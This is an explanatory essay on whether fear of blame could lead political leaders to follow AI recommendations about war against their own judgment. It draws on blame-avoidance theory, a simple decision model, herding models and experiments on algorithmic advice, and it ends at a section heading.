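# Blame avoidance as a political incentive to defer to AI recommendations

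## What is blame avoidance, and how could it shape a leader's use of AI advice?

Blame avoidance is what officials do to prevent, reduce or redirect blame, before or after something goes wrong. Political scientists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in domestic policy, in cases such as pension cuts, military base closures and failed public projects. It is also relevant to war. A president or prime minister who orders a strike, or declines to order one, may have to answer for the result to voters, a legislature, an inquiry or a court, and having followed expert advice may help them then.

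In a typical democracy, senior officers and intelligence officials supply assessments and options, and a civilian leader makes the decision. Until recently these experts were all people, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce some of this advice. Here, an AI adviser means a system that gives a human decision-maker assessments or recommendations but does not make the decision.

Fear of blame could push leaders to follow such a system against their own judgment, and to ask fewer questions about it, if they believe that following AI advice reduces blame. Only this belief can influence a leader at the moment of decision. Whether it is correct matters later, when the public reacts to a failure and other leaders draw their own lessons from that reaction.

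### Why politicians fear blame more than they want credit

R. Kent Weaver, an American political scientist, set out the standard theory in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argued that politicians care mainly about avoiding blame for unpopular actions, and less about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains. Suppose a government closes a hospital in one town and opens an equally good one in another. As many people gain as lose, but if the losers are more likely to remember it at the next election, the government loses support over a policy that did no net harm. A politician who understands this will pass up some popular actions to avoid unpopular ones. Weaver also argued that politicians will give up discretion, meaning their own freedom to choose, even when keeping it would offer them important opportunities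 to claim credit.

Weaver returned to the subject in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), which separated two psychological tendencies behind the pattern. One is loss aversion, the finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The other is that people notice negative information more than positive information. Political opponents exploit both. Weaver argued that polarised parties, close national elections and many outside groups with money to spend had made attacks more rewarding in American politics, where simple negative messages are powerful. If a leader rejected a computer's recommendation and the military operation failed, opponents could easily build such a message around that decision.

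The strength of the motive depends on how much of a threat politicians perceive. A leader who has a large majority, or who will never face the voters again, may feel little threat. The claim that leaders fear blame is also about averages, and does not imply that every leader in every crisis will think first of the inquiry that might follow.

Across the two papers Weaver describes a number of strategies that politicians use when the fear does take hold. With an example of each, they include:

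- limiting the agenda: a government keeps pension cuts out of parliament until after an election;
- finding a scapegoat: a minister dismisses the head of an agency when one of the minister's own policies fails;
- passing the buck: Congress leaves it to a commission to choose which military bases to close;
- jumping on the bandwagon: a legislator who dislikes a popular bill votes for it once it is sure to pass;
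- circling the wagons: rival party leaders strike a budget deal in private and then defend it together, as President Obama and the Speaker of the House, John Boehner, tried to do;
- government by autopilot: a law raises the retirement age whenever people live longer, so that no politician has to vote for the increase.

Of the ways to avoid blame, passing the buck is the most like following advice, and the base-closing commissions show that how well it works depends heavily on the rules. Almost every member of Congress could agree that the country had too many military bases, but almost none wanted to lose one at home. Under the procedure Weaver describes, Congress could only accept or reject a commission's findings as a whole, and in several rounds the findings took effect automatically unless Congress voted them down. A member could therefore protest the closure of a local base without being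 able to prevent it.

Other commissions gave politicians no protection from blame. In 2001 President George W. Bush appointed one on Social Security, the public pension system, and required its members to accept five of his principles in advance. Democrats attacked it as stacked. It offered several options instead of a single recommendation, to avoid creating a target that could hurt Republican candidates in 2002. An adviser seems to give little protection if people think the politician decided the advice in advance.

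Weaver concludes that failed commissions far outnumber successful ones. Congress has refused to give commissions strong procedural powers over taxes and welfare entitlements, because they might recommend something that legislators disliked and could not block. Politicians also keep a way out of automatic rules. Swedish and German governments, for example, softened their "autopilot" pension cuts when elections approached. If the same holds for war, where the stakes for a leader are very high, leaders would probably want advice that they can cite and resist arrangements that bind them.

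Deferring to an AI adviser differs from these cases in a more important way. Legislators who handed base closures to a commission generally wanted the closures but wanted somebody else to take the blame, whereas a leader who defers to an AI follows a recommendation that the leader's own judgment of the evidence would not support. The commissions are therefore good evidence that politicians will seek protection when doing what they already favour, but much weaker evidence that they will do what they think is mistaken to get that protection. Jumping on the bandwagon is a better precedent for this, since a legislator who votes for a disliked bill does give up a policy preference to escape blame. But a bad bill rarely does harm comparable to that of a bad war, and a leader expects to suffer some of the harm from a lost war whatever the excuse.

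### Where following advice fits

In his 2010 book *The Blame Game*, the British political scientist Christopher Hood sorted blame avoidance strategies into three broad types. As Boerbaitz explains in a review of the book, presentational strategies aim to change what people think, by spinning the story, managing the press or avoiding attention. Agency strategies aim to change who is formally responsible, by moving tasks and powers between people and organisations. Policy and operational strategies change what officials do and how they do it, for example by having staff follow a strict protocol so that nobody has to defend a personal choice.

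Following a recommendation can be any of the three strategies. A defence ministry that routinely acts on a system's threat assessments has chosen an operational strategy. A leader who gives an AI unit formal charge of those assessments is using an agency strategy, because a mistaken assessment is then the unit's mistake rather than the leader's. A leader who tells parliament after a disaster that the best available system had recommended the operation is using a presentational strategy. The leader hopes to gain "cover", which here means the reduction in blame that an official gets, or expects to get, from having followed advice.

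Political scientists also divide blame avoidance by its timing. Anticipatory blame avoidance happens before a failure becomes public. Officials try to keep a risky matter from attracting notice, or arrange for others to share the responsibility if it does. For instance, officials who decide on the early release of dangerous prisoners often rely on expert commissions to back up decisions for which they are politically responsible. Reactive blame avoidance begins once the failure is public, when the official justifies the decision, denies responsibility, launches an inquiry or demotes a subordinate.

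Officials weigh blame avoidance differently before and after a failure. Before a failure, an official who hands a decision to somebody else also gives away the credit if it turns out well. That loss could be large in war, where victory can make a leader's reputation. After a failure, there is no credit left to lose, so the official will use any excuse available. But the available excuses depend on what the official did earlier, because nobody can credibly claim to have relied on an expert body they consulted only after the event. Following an AI recommendation is therefore an anticipatory act that helps the leader, if it ever does, in the reactive phase. To have the excuse later, the leader has to accept the recommendation at the time, and preferably leave a record of having done so.

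This makes anticipatory blame avoidance hard to detect, and where it works best there is no scandal to study. Boerbaitz raises a related objection against Hood. To show that an official acted to avoid blame, one must either uncover the official's real motives or guess at them from the consequences, and an honest reformer may produce the same consequences. An agency head who sets up an advisory board after a failure might want protection from blame or might want good advice. This difficulty also applies to AI. A leader might make the same decision to follow a system's recommendation to avoid blame, out of trust in the system, or because of automation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, and it can affect people who have nothing to fear.

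According to Boerbaitz, Hood argues that leaders don't always have to choose between protecting themselves and governing well, since a defensive reorganisation can also make an agency work better. The same may be true of following AI advice. If an AI adviser judges a certain kind of question better than the leader does, a leader who follows it only to avoid blame will decide better than one who has the courage to follow a hunch. Deference is worrying when the leader's doubts about the advice are well founded, or would have proved so if anyone had looked into them.

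The strategies politicians use to avoid blame do not necessarily work. Miller and Reeves (2022), in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, ran survey experiments on how elected executives present themselves in a crisis. Executives who accepted blame kept more public support than those who deflected it, chiefly because accepting blame made them look like better leaders. The experiments concern what a politician says in a crisis rather than whether they followed advice beforehand, and support for a leader is not quite the reverse of blame. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an excuse works on the public just because politicians often use it, since they may keep deflecting blame because they believe it works.

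### Blame, responsibility and accountability

Everyday speech uses these three words almost interchangeably, which confuses arguments about AI in war. Here, blame means other people's judgment that someone is at fault for a bad outcome, together with the political, legal or social consequences that follow. To blame someone, people must believe both that something harmful happened and that this person was responsible for it. A leader can try to avoid blame by changing either belief.

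Moral responsibility concerns what a person deserves. Philosophers usually assess it by asking what the person knew or should have known, and how much control the person had. Accountability, by contrast, is an institutional relation in which an official has to explain a decision to a body, such as a parliament or a court, that can impose consequences.

Accountability, blame and moral responsibility often don't coincide. For example, a defence minister might resign because a junior officer fired on a civilian ship against orders. The minister is accountable and may attract a great deal of blame, but bears little moral responsibility if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the incident. Conversely, a prime minister who approves a reckless raid without reading the intelligence has done something wrong, but will probably be praised if the raid happens to succeed.

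Cover reduces only the blame a leader receives. If the public goes easier on a leader for following an AI recommendation, that doesn't mean the leader deserved less criticism or no longer has a duty to explain the decision. An official may also confuse blame with responsibility, and feel less responsible because an AI system's recommendation matched their own view. Philosophers of war worry about this problem, which can arise even when the official has no fear of blame.

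### Taking a machine's advice and handing it the decision

*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection on AI and the decision to go to war. Toni Erskine works on international politics at the Australian National University, and Steven Miller works on security at Harvard. They point out that most writing on military AI deals with the battlefield, covering autonomous weapons or systems that recommend targets once a war has begun. They focus on the earlier decision whether to fight, and distinguish two ways AI could affect it.

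On the first route, an automated system takes an action by itself that amounts to starting a conflict. A state might program its networks to strike back at a cyber attack, or two countries' autonomous underwater vehicles might react to one another and escalate an encounter that neither government intended. On the second route, a decision-support system gives predictions or recommendations to people deliberating. Such systems may replace some of the people in the decision chain, but humans still make the final decision on whether to use force.

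The blame-avoidance argument applies chiefly to the second route, in which a leader receives advice and still has to choose. That leader can err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. A leader who has handed the decision to a machine in advance has no recommendation to follow or reject when the crisis comes, so any blame attaches to the earlier choice to automate. An override is a decision that goes against the recommendation, whether the leader refuses a strike that the system recommended or orders one that it advised against.

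The line between advice and delegation will not always be sharp. If a recommendation takes effect unless the leader objects within two minutes, it is formally advice but close to delegation in practice, much as the base-closing lists became policy unless Congress stopped them. The kind of advice also matters. A prediction describes what is likely to happen, for example that an adversary will probably attack within two days. A recommendation proposes a response, such as striking first. A leader who accepts the prediction must still decide whether to strike, wait or negotiate, so the prediction offers an excuse for misjudging the adversary but a much weaker one for choosing war.

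Erskine and Miller describe it as "imminent and inevitable" that existing AI systems will contribute more directly to decisions on the use of force. They note that AI already contributes indirectly, through intelligence collection and analysis. They also cite reports that Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, and Silicon Valley contractors working with American special forces have tested systems for anticipating an adversary's attacks.

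The suppliers have also moved closer to governments. In November 2024 Anthropic joined with the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies. The same month Meta opened its Llama models to such agencies, and Scale AI built a version that it promoted for planning military operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but kept its ban on weapons development. That December it announced a partnership on air defence with the arms company Anduril.

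These facts support the claim that AI output will reach the people who advise leaders. They are weaker evidence that a head of government will one day face an explicit AI recommendation for or against war. An assessment may pass through several people before it reaches the leader, and the general who presents it may not mention the software. A leader who does not know that software produced the advice can hardly blame the software for it, although the general might.

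Erskine and Miller argue that leaders might defer to AI because people mistake fluent systems for ones that reason and seek truth. In their account, this mistake adds to automation bias and could also lead people to treat a machine as able to bear responsibility, and so let political and military leaders "off the moral hook". The account rests partly on the disputable view that language models only imitate deliberation and judgment. The argument from blame avoidance does not depend on that view. A leader could understand accurately what a system can do, think it was wrong about a particular crisis, and still follow its advice because of what people would say afterwards. Teaching leaders how AI works would not prevent this kind of deference.

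### The argument in five steps

The strongest plausible case that blame avoidance would lead leaders to defer to AI military advice is as follows.

1. Leaders fear blame for military failure, and the fear is strong enough to affect what they decide as well as how they later explain it.
2. They expect that, if an operation fails, they will attract less blame for having followed an AI adviser's recommendation. The expectation may be false and still have its effect.
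3. They expect that they will attract more blame if they override the recommendation and the result is bad. This is a separate claim from the one before it: the public might punish a leader for ignoring a machine's warning without forgiving a leader who obeyed one.
4. So in some cases they will follow recommendations that their own judgment of the evidence would not support. For this to happen, the expected saving in blame has to outweigh whatever they think they lose by making the worse decision, including the credit for a success of their own.
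5. They will also question the recommendations less, because a question might turn up a flaw, and a known flaw would make following the advice harder to excuse. This does not follow from deference alone. A leader who expects an inquiry might ask more questions, if only to have asked them.

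## When does fear of blame make following a recommendation the safer choice?

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, the legal scholar Harry Surden (2019) imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score. The defendant then commits a crime, and critics can point to a precise-looking number in the record that the judge overrode. A judge who had followed the score could have cited it as a justification whatever happened next, so Surden concludes that adopting the recommendation is the "safer route". Surden thinks this is bad because the scores look more exact than they are, and because accountability shifts from the judge towards the system and, since private firms own many of the systems, from the public sector towards the private sector.

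The example mixes two differences in blame. The judge expects more blame for a mistake that goes against the score than for one that agrees with it. The judge also expects more blame for releasing someone dangerous than for jailing someone harmless, because nobody sees what the jailed person would have done if released. A simple model can separate the two differences.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a leader must choose between two options, such as striking and holding back, and exactly one will succeed. An AI adviser recommends one. After considering all the evidence, including the AI's advice, the leader thinks the recommendation is right with probability p. This model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real leader.

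If the chosen course fails, the leader counts the harm as a loss L, which may be larger or smaller than the harm deserves. The leader also expects blame of bF after following the recommendation or bO after overriding it.

Following fails with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)(L + bF). Overriding fails whenever the recommendation was right, so its expected cost is p(L + bO). The leader follows when

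(1 − p)(L + bF) < p(L + bO),

which rearranges to

p > (L + bF) / (2L + bF + bO).

The threshold on the right is how likely the recommendation must be to be correct before the leader will follow it. Some examples:

| L | bF | bO | The leader follows when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 7/22, about 0.32 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 15/22, about 0.68 |
| 5 | 22 | 30 | 27/62, about 0.44 |
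| 50 | 2 | 10 | 52/112, about 0.46 |

When the two kinds of blame are equal, the threshold is 0.5 however large they are. A leader who greatly fears blame but expects the same amount either way will choose the course more likely to succeed. Fear of blame therefore produces deference only if the leader expects more blame after a failed override than after a failure that followed advice. The overall level of blame affects only how much a given difference matters. A gap of 8 moves the threshold a long way when the blame is 2 and 10, and much less when it is 22 and 30. The gap also matters less if the leader cares a great deal about the harm, as the last row shows.

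Blame changes the decision only for recommendations that the leader would otherwise reject. If the blame for a failure is 2 after following and 10 after overriding, it changes the decision when the leader thinks the recommendation has between a 32% and a 50% chance of being right. Suppose p is 0.4. Following has an expected cost of 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, and overriding has an expected cost of 0.4 × 15 = 6, so the leader follows. This raises the chance of failure from 40% to 60%, but the leader accepts that because the expected blame falls from 4 to 1.2. If p were 0.7, the leader would have followed anyway, and if it were 0.2, the leader would override despite the blame. Fear of blame will therefore change few decisions if the leader usually finds the adviser convincing, even when that fear is strong.

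Automation bias would instead make p too high. Fear of blame leaves p alone and lowers the threshold that p has to pass.

The amounts bF and bO are the blame the leader expects when deciding. Suppose the public would actually assign blame of 6 in either case. A leader who expects bF = 2 and bO = 10 will still follow at p = 0.4, accepting a higher risk of failure even though following wouldn't reduce the blame for it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, presented Americans with a scenario much like Surden's and found no support for the difference in blame that it assumes, but a judge unaware of these results might still defer.

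Politicians may well misjudge the public on this point. In *Politicians' Theories of Voting Behavior*, Lucas and colleagues (2024) interviewed nearly 1,000 politicians in 11 countries and surveyed more than 12,000 citizens. The politicians had a much less flattering view of how people decide their votes than the citizens did, and thought policy mattered less. The study does not establish which group was right, and it concerned voting rather than blame for taking advice. Still, the gap makes it risky to use citizens' poll answers to infer what leaders expect.

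### Recommendations that change the cost of a mistake

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the same incentive more formally. In the model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one, as a judge does between jail and release. The human and the algorithm each have information that the other lacks. For example, the judge hears the defendant answer questions in court, while the algorithm draws on a large database of past defendants.

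A decision-maker loses cI by being needlessly cautious and cII by taking a risk that ends badly. Without a recommendation, it is best to take the risk only when the probability of a bad outcome is at most cI / (cI + cII). McLaughlin and Spiess add an extra loss, Δ, for mistakes that go against the recommendation. If the algorithm recommends the safe action, the decision-maker takes the risk only when that probability is at most cI / (cI + cII + Δ). If cI and cII are both 7 and Δ is 8, the limit falls from 1/2 to 7/22. The 7 is the harm plus the blame that any failure brings, and the 8 is the additional blame for having ignored advice, so this is the 0.32 in the table above.

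A recommendation therefore has two effects in their model. It improves decisions by giving the decision-maker information, but it also distorts them by making some mistakes worse for the decision-maker than others. A judge who noticed something reassuring in court but jails the defendant anyway wastes knowledge that only a human in the room could have. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings this waste is so large that any recommendation is worse than none.

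They also find that the extra loss tends to matter more when the decision is hard. Someone who is sure of the answer can ignore the recommendation because they have no mistake to fear, but someone who will probably be wrong either way may choose mainly by which mistake the algorithm recommended. Decisions about war are often hard in this sense, because the evidence is poor and every option may end badly.

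A leader who is certain that the recommendation is wrong might still follow it if overriding it carried a penalty regardless of the result. For instance, the leader might have to defend the override to a hostile committee before anyone knows how the operation will turn out. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a flat penalty like this can lead a decision-maker to follow advice they know is wrong. In the simple model with L = 5 and no other blame, any flat penalty above 5 is enough.

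Δ might exist for two reasons. The first is institutional. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that the treatment did not depart from accepted practice, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire who did well on the pre-employment test. The second is loss aversion, if people measure losses against the recommended action. Both reasons lead to the same choices, so a leader who did not fear blame could behave just like one who did. Evidence that officials follow algorithms too much therefore does not show that they are trying to avoid blame.

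In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, advice increases the penalty for mistakes that go against it. Albright's model of bail decisions, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, instead assumes that a recommendation reduces the penalty for mistakes that agree with it. Either change is enough to produce deference.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers could reduce the problem by having the algorithm recommend the over-followed action less often, or return "don't know" in uncertain cases. If a "don't know" carries no extra loss, some way of giving advice always lets the human and the algorithm together do at least as well as either alone. That condition could easily fail in war, because after a disastrous raid, opponents would emphasize that even the algorithm had not recommended it.

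McLaughlin and Spiess point out that pressure to follow the algorithm may even improve decisions if the decision-maker's priorities are already distorted. For example, a leader who is too keen to fight might start fewer foolish wars if they risked blame for overruling a cautious adviser.

### Why a failed override might look incompetent

These models assume that overriding a recommendation brings extra blame. A theory about investment managers suggests where that blame might come from. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information.

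Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) describe the model in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. Two managers, here called Ana and Ben, decide in turn whether to make the same investment. Each may be able or poor at the job, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. An able manager gets an informative private signal about the investment, while a poor manager's signal is noise. If both managers are able, they get the same signal; otherwise, their signals are independent. Employers later assess both managers by their decisions and the investment's outcome.

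Suppose Ana invests and Ben then gets a bad signal. If Ben refuses and the investment pays off, he looks bad at his job because he contradicted a colleague and was wrong. If he invests and it fails, his employer can suppose that he and Ana are both competent but were misled by the same evidence. Ben therefore invests whatever his signal is. Ana welcomes this because his agreement protects her from blame too. If more managers follow, they all copy Ana, and no one else ever learns what their signals were.

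If an AI adviser takes Ana's place and people think the system is good, they will expect a competent leader to usually agree with it. They will see a failed override as a sign of incompetence, and a failure that followed the advice as bad luck. So bO would be larger than bF even though nobody had set out to punish leaders for overriding.

The comparison has a weak point. Ben's excuse works because able managers make the same mistakes, but AI systems sometimes make mistakes that no competent person would. If a system classified a wedding party as a troop convoy, a leader who approved the strike would not look like an able person misled by difficult evidence.

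*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000), a comment on the original paper, showed that managers will generally herd even if the errors of able managers are unrelated. Suppose people initially think the investment has a 60% chance of succeeding. Ana's decision to invest is good news and Ben's signal is equally bad news, so they cancel out and Ben's estimate is also 60%. He wants to look like a good forecaster, so he backs the more likely outcome and invests.

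That can be a mistake even though success is likely. If success earns 1 and failure loses 2, the investment loses 0.2 on average and Ben should refuse. But his reputation depends on whether he predicted the result correctly, not on the size of the loss. A leader with the same motive might approve a raid that would probably work, even if its failure could start a war.

The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* implies that people with high reputations herd less, because they have more confidence in their own information and suffer less after a bad outcome. On that view, a popular leader could overrule an AI recommendation at less political risk than a leader whose competence is already in doubt.

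### When leaders would override too often

Concern for reputation can also make people reject good advice. *Strategic consultation in the presence of career concerns* (Levy, 2000) presents a theoretical model in which some decision-makers contradict their advisers too much, or avoid consulting them even when the advice is free. This makes sense if following advice looks like something anybody could do. An elected leader also risks appearing to abdicate by letting an adviser make a decision the leader was elected to make. If leaders expect more blame for this than for ignoring a machine, bF exceeds bO. If bF is 10 and bO is 2, the leader rejects every recommendation with less than a 68% chance of being right, including many that are probably correct.

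There is some evidence of this fear. In interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), one participant said judges might hesitate to rely on AI because an incorrect decision could become a "political liability" if they later ran for office. Surden expected the opposite of judges, though this is one person's account of what others might fear.

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) asked 220 Americans to classify 50 blurred images. After each answer, they saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half were told that the caller would also review how often they had switched and compare it with the average. They used the AI's answer about 10% less often than the other half and were 2.7 percentage points less accurate. Being seen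 to switch put only a stranger's good opinion of them at risk. A war leader has much more at stake, and also has to fear having ignored the machine if the decision fails. The experiment shows only that being watched does not always push people towards the recommendation.

### Relaxing the assumptions

With only two courses, a failed override proves that the AI was right. Real leaders can usually also blockade, negotiate, threaten or wait, so when an override fails, the recommended course might have failed too. This can make deference worse. Suppose the leader is certain that the recommended plan will fail, and the best alternative has a 40% chance of success. With L = 5, and blame of 2 for a failed recommendation and 10 for a failed override, following the recommendation brings a loss of 7, while the alternative brings an expected loss of 0.6 × 15 = 9, so the leader chooses the plan that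 is sure to fail. This result assumes that critics punish any failed override in full. If they could see that the recommended plan was hopeless and blamed the leader only 2, the alternative's expected loss would be 4.2 and the leader would choose it. But people rarely learn what a rejected military plan would have done.

Equal blame for following and overriding a recommendation is neutral only when the two possible mistakes are equally harmful. Suppose the AI recommends a strike, and the leader would suffer a harm of 20 from a mistaken strike and 5 from mistakenly holding back. Without blame, the leader would strike only if p, the probability that striking is right, were above 20/25, or 0.8. If either mistake also brings blame of 6, the threshold drops to 26/37, or about 0.70, because the added blame makes the leader treat the two mistakes as more alike than they are. With blame of 2 for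 following and 10 for overriding, the threshold falls further, to 22/37, or about 0.59.

If the AI recommends holding back instead, the same blame of 2 and 10 gives a threshold of 7/37, about 0.19, which is almost the same as the 0.2 that would apply with no blame. In this example, fear of blame distorts the response to aggressive advice far more than to cautious advice.

The model also does not distinguish blame for acting from blame for failing to act. McLaughlin and Spiess note that needless caution often goes unnoticed. For example, a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face an outcry, and no one sees how well a rejected job applicant would have performed. Work on the reputations of expert advisers makes a similar assumption. In Lukyanov's model in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), an expert's reputation does not change when the safe option is taken,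 because nobody learns anything. In *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), the same feature leads advisers to hold back some risky recommendations worth making.

A leader in this position may resist a recommendation to strike. Suppose L is 5 for either mistake, a failed strike brings blame of 6 even when the AI recommended it, and a missed opportunity brings blame of only 2. The leader will then strike only if p is above 11/18, about 0.61, and will sometimes hold back when the AI is probably right. In war, though, inaction sometimes draws more blame than this. If the AI warned of an attack and the attack came, people would first ask why the leader had waited. A written recommendation could make even a missed opportunity easier to notice, since opponents could use it to show that the AI had advised the leader to act.

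A leader may also care about how history will judge them. If this means caring more about what happens to the country, L rises and the threshold moves back towards 0.5, as it does in the table when L is 50. If it means wanting credit, the model needs another term. Suppose a successful override earns the leader credit of 10, because the judgment was the leader's own, while a success that followed the machine earns 2. With L = 5 and blame of 2 and 10, the threshold becomes 17/34, or 0.5, so the desire for credit cancels the fear of blame. Weaver's argument that politicians care more about blame than credit suggests that few would weigh the two so evenly, but a leader who will never face another election might. Historians may also read private notes in which the leader doubted the recommendation, and they could judge a leader who followed it anyway more harshly than one who was honestly wrong.

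## Do people blame an official less for following an algorithm?

To test whether advice reduces the blame an official receives, an experiment has to compare blame for a failure after the official took advice with blame for the same failure when there was no adviser. Testing whether fear of blame could make leaders defer requires comparing the blame for following advice with the blame for overriding it, because deference in the simple model depends on that difference.

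Researchers have tested one or both comparisons for decisions by judges, doctors, public agencies and players of money games. Nearly all the people assigning blame were members of the public.

### When somebody else makes the choice

People shift blame by handing a decision to another person. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) measured this in a game played for money by students in Zurich. Each group had a chooser, a deputy and two recipients. The chooser could split 20 points equally, or unfairly, with 9 each for the chooser and the deputy and 1 for each recipient. The chooser could instead make the deputy decide. Afterwards, one recipient could give up a point to take up to seven from the other players.

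Recipients took an average of 4.27 points from choosers who picked the unfair split themselves, but only 1.31 from choosers who delegated to a deputy who then picked it. They took 3.96 points from the deputy. The chooser gained just as much from the unfair split either way, and everyone knew that the deputy would gain from it too. Recipients did not become harsher towards delegators over ten rounds. Choosers delegated more than three times as often when recipients could punish them as when they could not.

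In another version, choosers could delegate only to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split. When it did, recipients took 2.98 points from the chooser, compared with 4.64 when the chooser picked that split directly. Delegating to a die therefore removed about one-third of the punishment, compared with about two-thirds for delegating to a person. Bartling and Fischbacher had proposed a measure that assigns no responsibility to chance, which implied that using the die would not reduce choosers' punishment.

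An AI system falls somewhere between a human deputy and a die roll. Its output looks like a judgment, but nobody can punish it. The resemblance to judgment may matter, because people seem to blame an intermediary more readily if it appears to choose. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports that observers shifted punishment onto an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes, but not onto one who could only start a random draw.

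An obvious attempt to shift blame can also backfire. In an experiment reported in Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, some decision-makers had a spokesperson announce their unfair decisions. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more heavily than when decision-makers announced the decisions themselves. Spokespersons tended to express regret instead of explaining why the decision was necessary, and recipients seem to have taken the regret as an excuse.

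In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) had 149 people at a German university solve ten picture puzzles. Each then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards another participant's bonus. About half could delegate to a fellow participant, and the others to an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (4 euros).

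In the machine group, people whose own answer failed received an average of 8.53 units, and people who delegated to a machine that failed received 12.96. The corresponding averages in the human group were 7.29 and 8.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All four averages are positive, so "punishment" mostly meant a smaller reward. People who delegated to a machine were also rewarded no less after a success. They received 27.00 units, compared with 23.78 for people who succeeded on their own.

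Feier and colleagues conclude that people escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people, but their evidence is thin. The effect in the machine group was barely statistically significant, and a significant effect in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ. Payments varied so widely that the difference after a failure, 12.96 for those who delegated to a machine and 8.26 for those who delegated to a person, could also be due to chance.

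Both experiments also tested delegation rather than advice. Someone who delegates can say they didn't make the choice, but someone who takes advice can only say they had a good reason for theirs. The games also didn't allow overrides, so they can't show what people would think of one.

### The judge and the drunk driver

The experiment by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy is the closest test of advice to a public official. Respondents read about a judge sentencing a repeat drunk driver. In every version the judge grants probation, and the defendant then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. The judge decides alone in one version. In the other six, the judge has advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and grants probation either by following that advice or by overriding a recommendation of prison. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge, from 1 to 10.

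Ozer and colleagues predicted what Surden and others had feared, that following the algorithm would reduce blame and overriding it would increase blame. They tested this on two samples representative of the US population, one of 923 people who had passed attention checks and one of 1,842. Respondents put more blame on the judge who followed the algorithm (by about 9% of the scale) and the judge who overrode it (by about 6%) than on the judge who decided alone. Respondents also blamed the algorithm for its bad advice, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge.

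The probation officer's advice gave no more protection than the algorithm's, and none of the versions changed how likely respondents were to vote for the judge. Ozer and colleagues stress that the increases in blame were small. Contrary to the theory, respondents blamed the judge slightly more for following advice than for overriding it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

A 2022 repeat of the experiment, with 1,423 new respondents, included only the judge who decided alone and the two who had advice from the algorithm. The differences went in the same direction but were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The safest reading of the two studies is that advice from an algorithm made little difference to how much people blamed the judge.

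The averages hid a division among respondents. When the judge overrode the algorithm, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. Only the most trusting, a minority, blamed the judge more for overriding the algorithm than for deciding alone. The rest apparently thought it reasonable for a judge to disregard the algorithm. If voters judge leaders in the same way, a leader whose supporters trust experts risks more blame for a failed override than a populist does.

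Respondents in the second study also said whose evaluation the decision had reflected and whose it should have reflected. When the judge had followed the algorithm, they were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and those who said so blamed the judge more. They saw following the advice as a kind of abdication. Respondents often made the same point in written comments, for instance that judges "hold the office".

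Ozer and colleagues estimate that perceived abdication explains about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm, but the total effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and that part of it was only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also warn that this kind of analysis can make two things with a common cause look like cause and effect, and that their estimate was not very robust. Respondents knew that a pedestrian had died, and might not have objected to the same judge if the defendant had stayed sober.

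The judge who decided alone was described in different wording from the judges who received advice, and this may have affected the answers apart from any effect of the advice itself. The experiment also covers only one kind of mistake, since it has no version in which the judge jails someone harmless.

### Advice to be selfish

Advice did give decision-makers some protection from punishment in an experiment by Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*. Decision-makers could keep 100 points for themselves, or keep 60 and give 40 to a United Nations carbon-offset scheme. Some first read advice from either a person or the language model GPT-4, which recommended either the selfish option or the generous one. Then 633 Americans each decided how many of their own points, up to 20, to spend on punishing the decision-makers. Each point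 spent took three from the decision-maker.

These evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice, 4.34 punishing those who had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 punishing those who had ignored advice to be generous. So following selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about an eighth. Evaluators punished people the same amount whether the adviser was a person or an AI system, although they assigned slightly more of the responsibility to human advisers than to AI advisers when decision-makers followed the advice.

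This is the clearest evidence from a civilian experiment that an AI adviser's recommendation can reduce blame. However, the decision-makers knew exactly what would happen and chose to benefit themselves, rather than making a mistake. Leib and colleagues explain the result by what people infer about motives. A selfish choice looks less like the person's own idea if the adviser recommended it, and more deliberate if the person ignored advice to be generous. The result might therefore apply better to a leader accused of starting a war to win an election than to one who misjudged the enemy.

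The design may also have made advice seem more important than usual. Every evaluator judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour, so the contrasts were easy to notice.

### Doctors before mock juries

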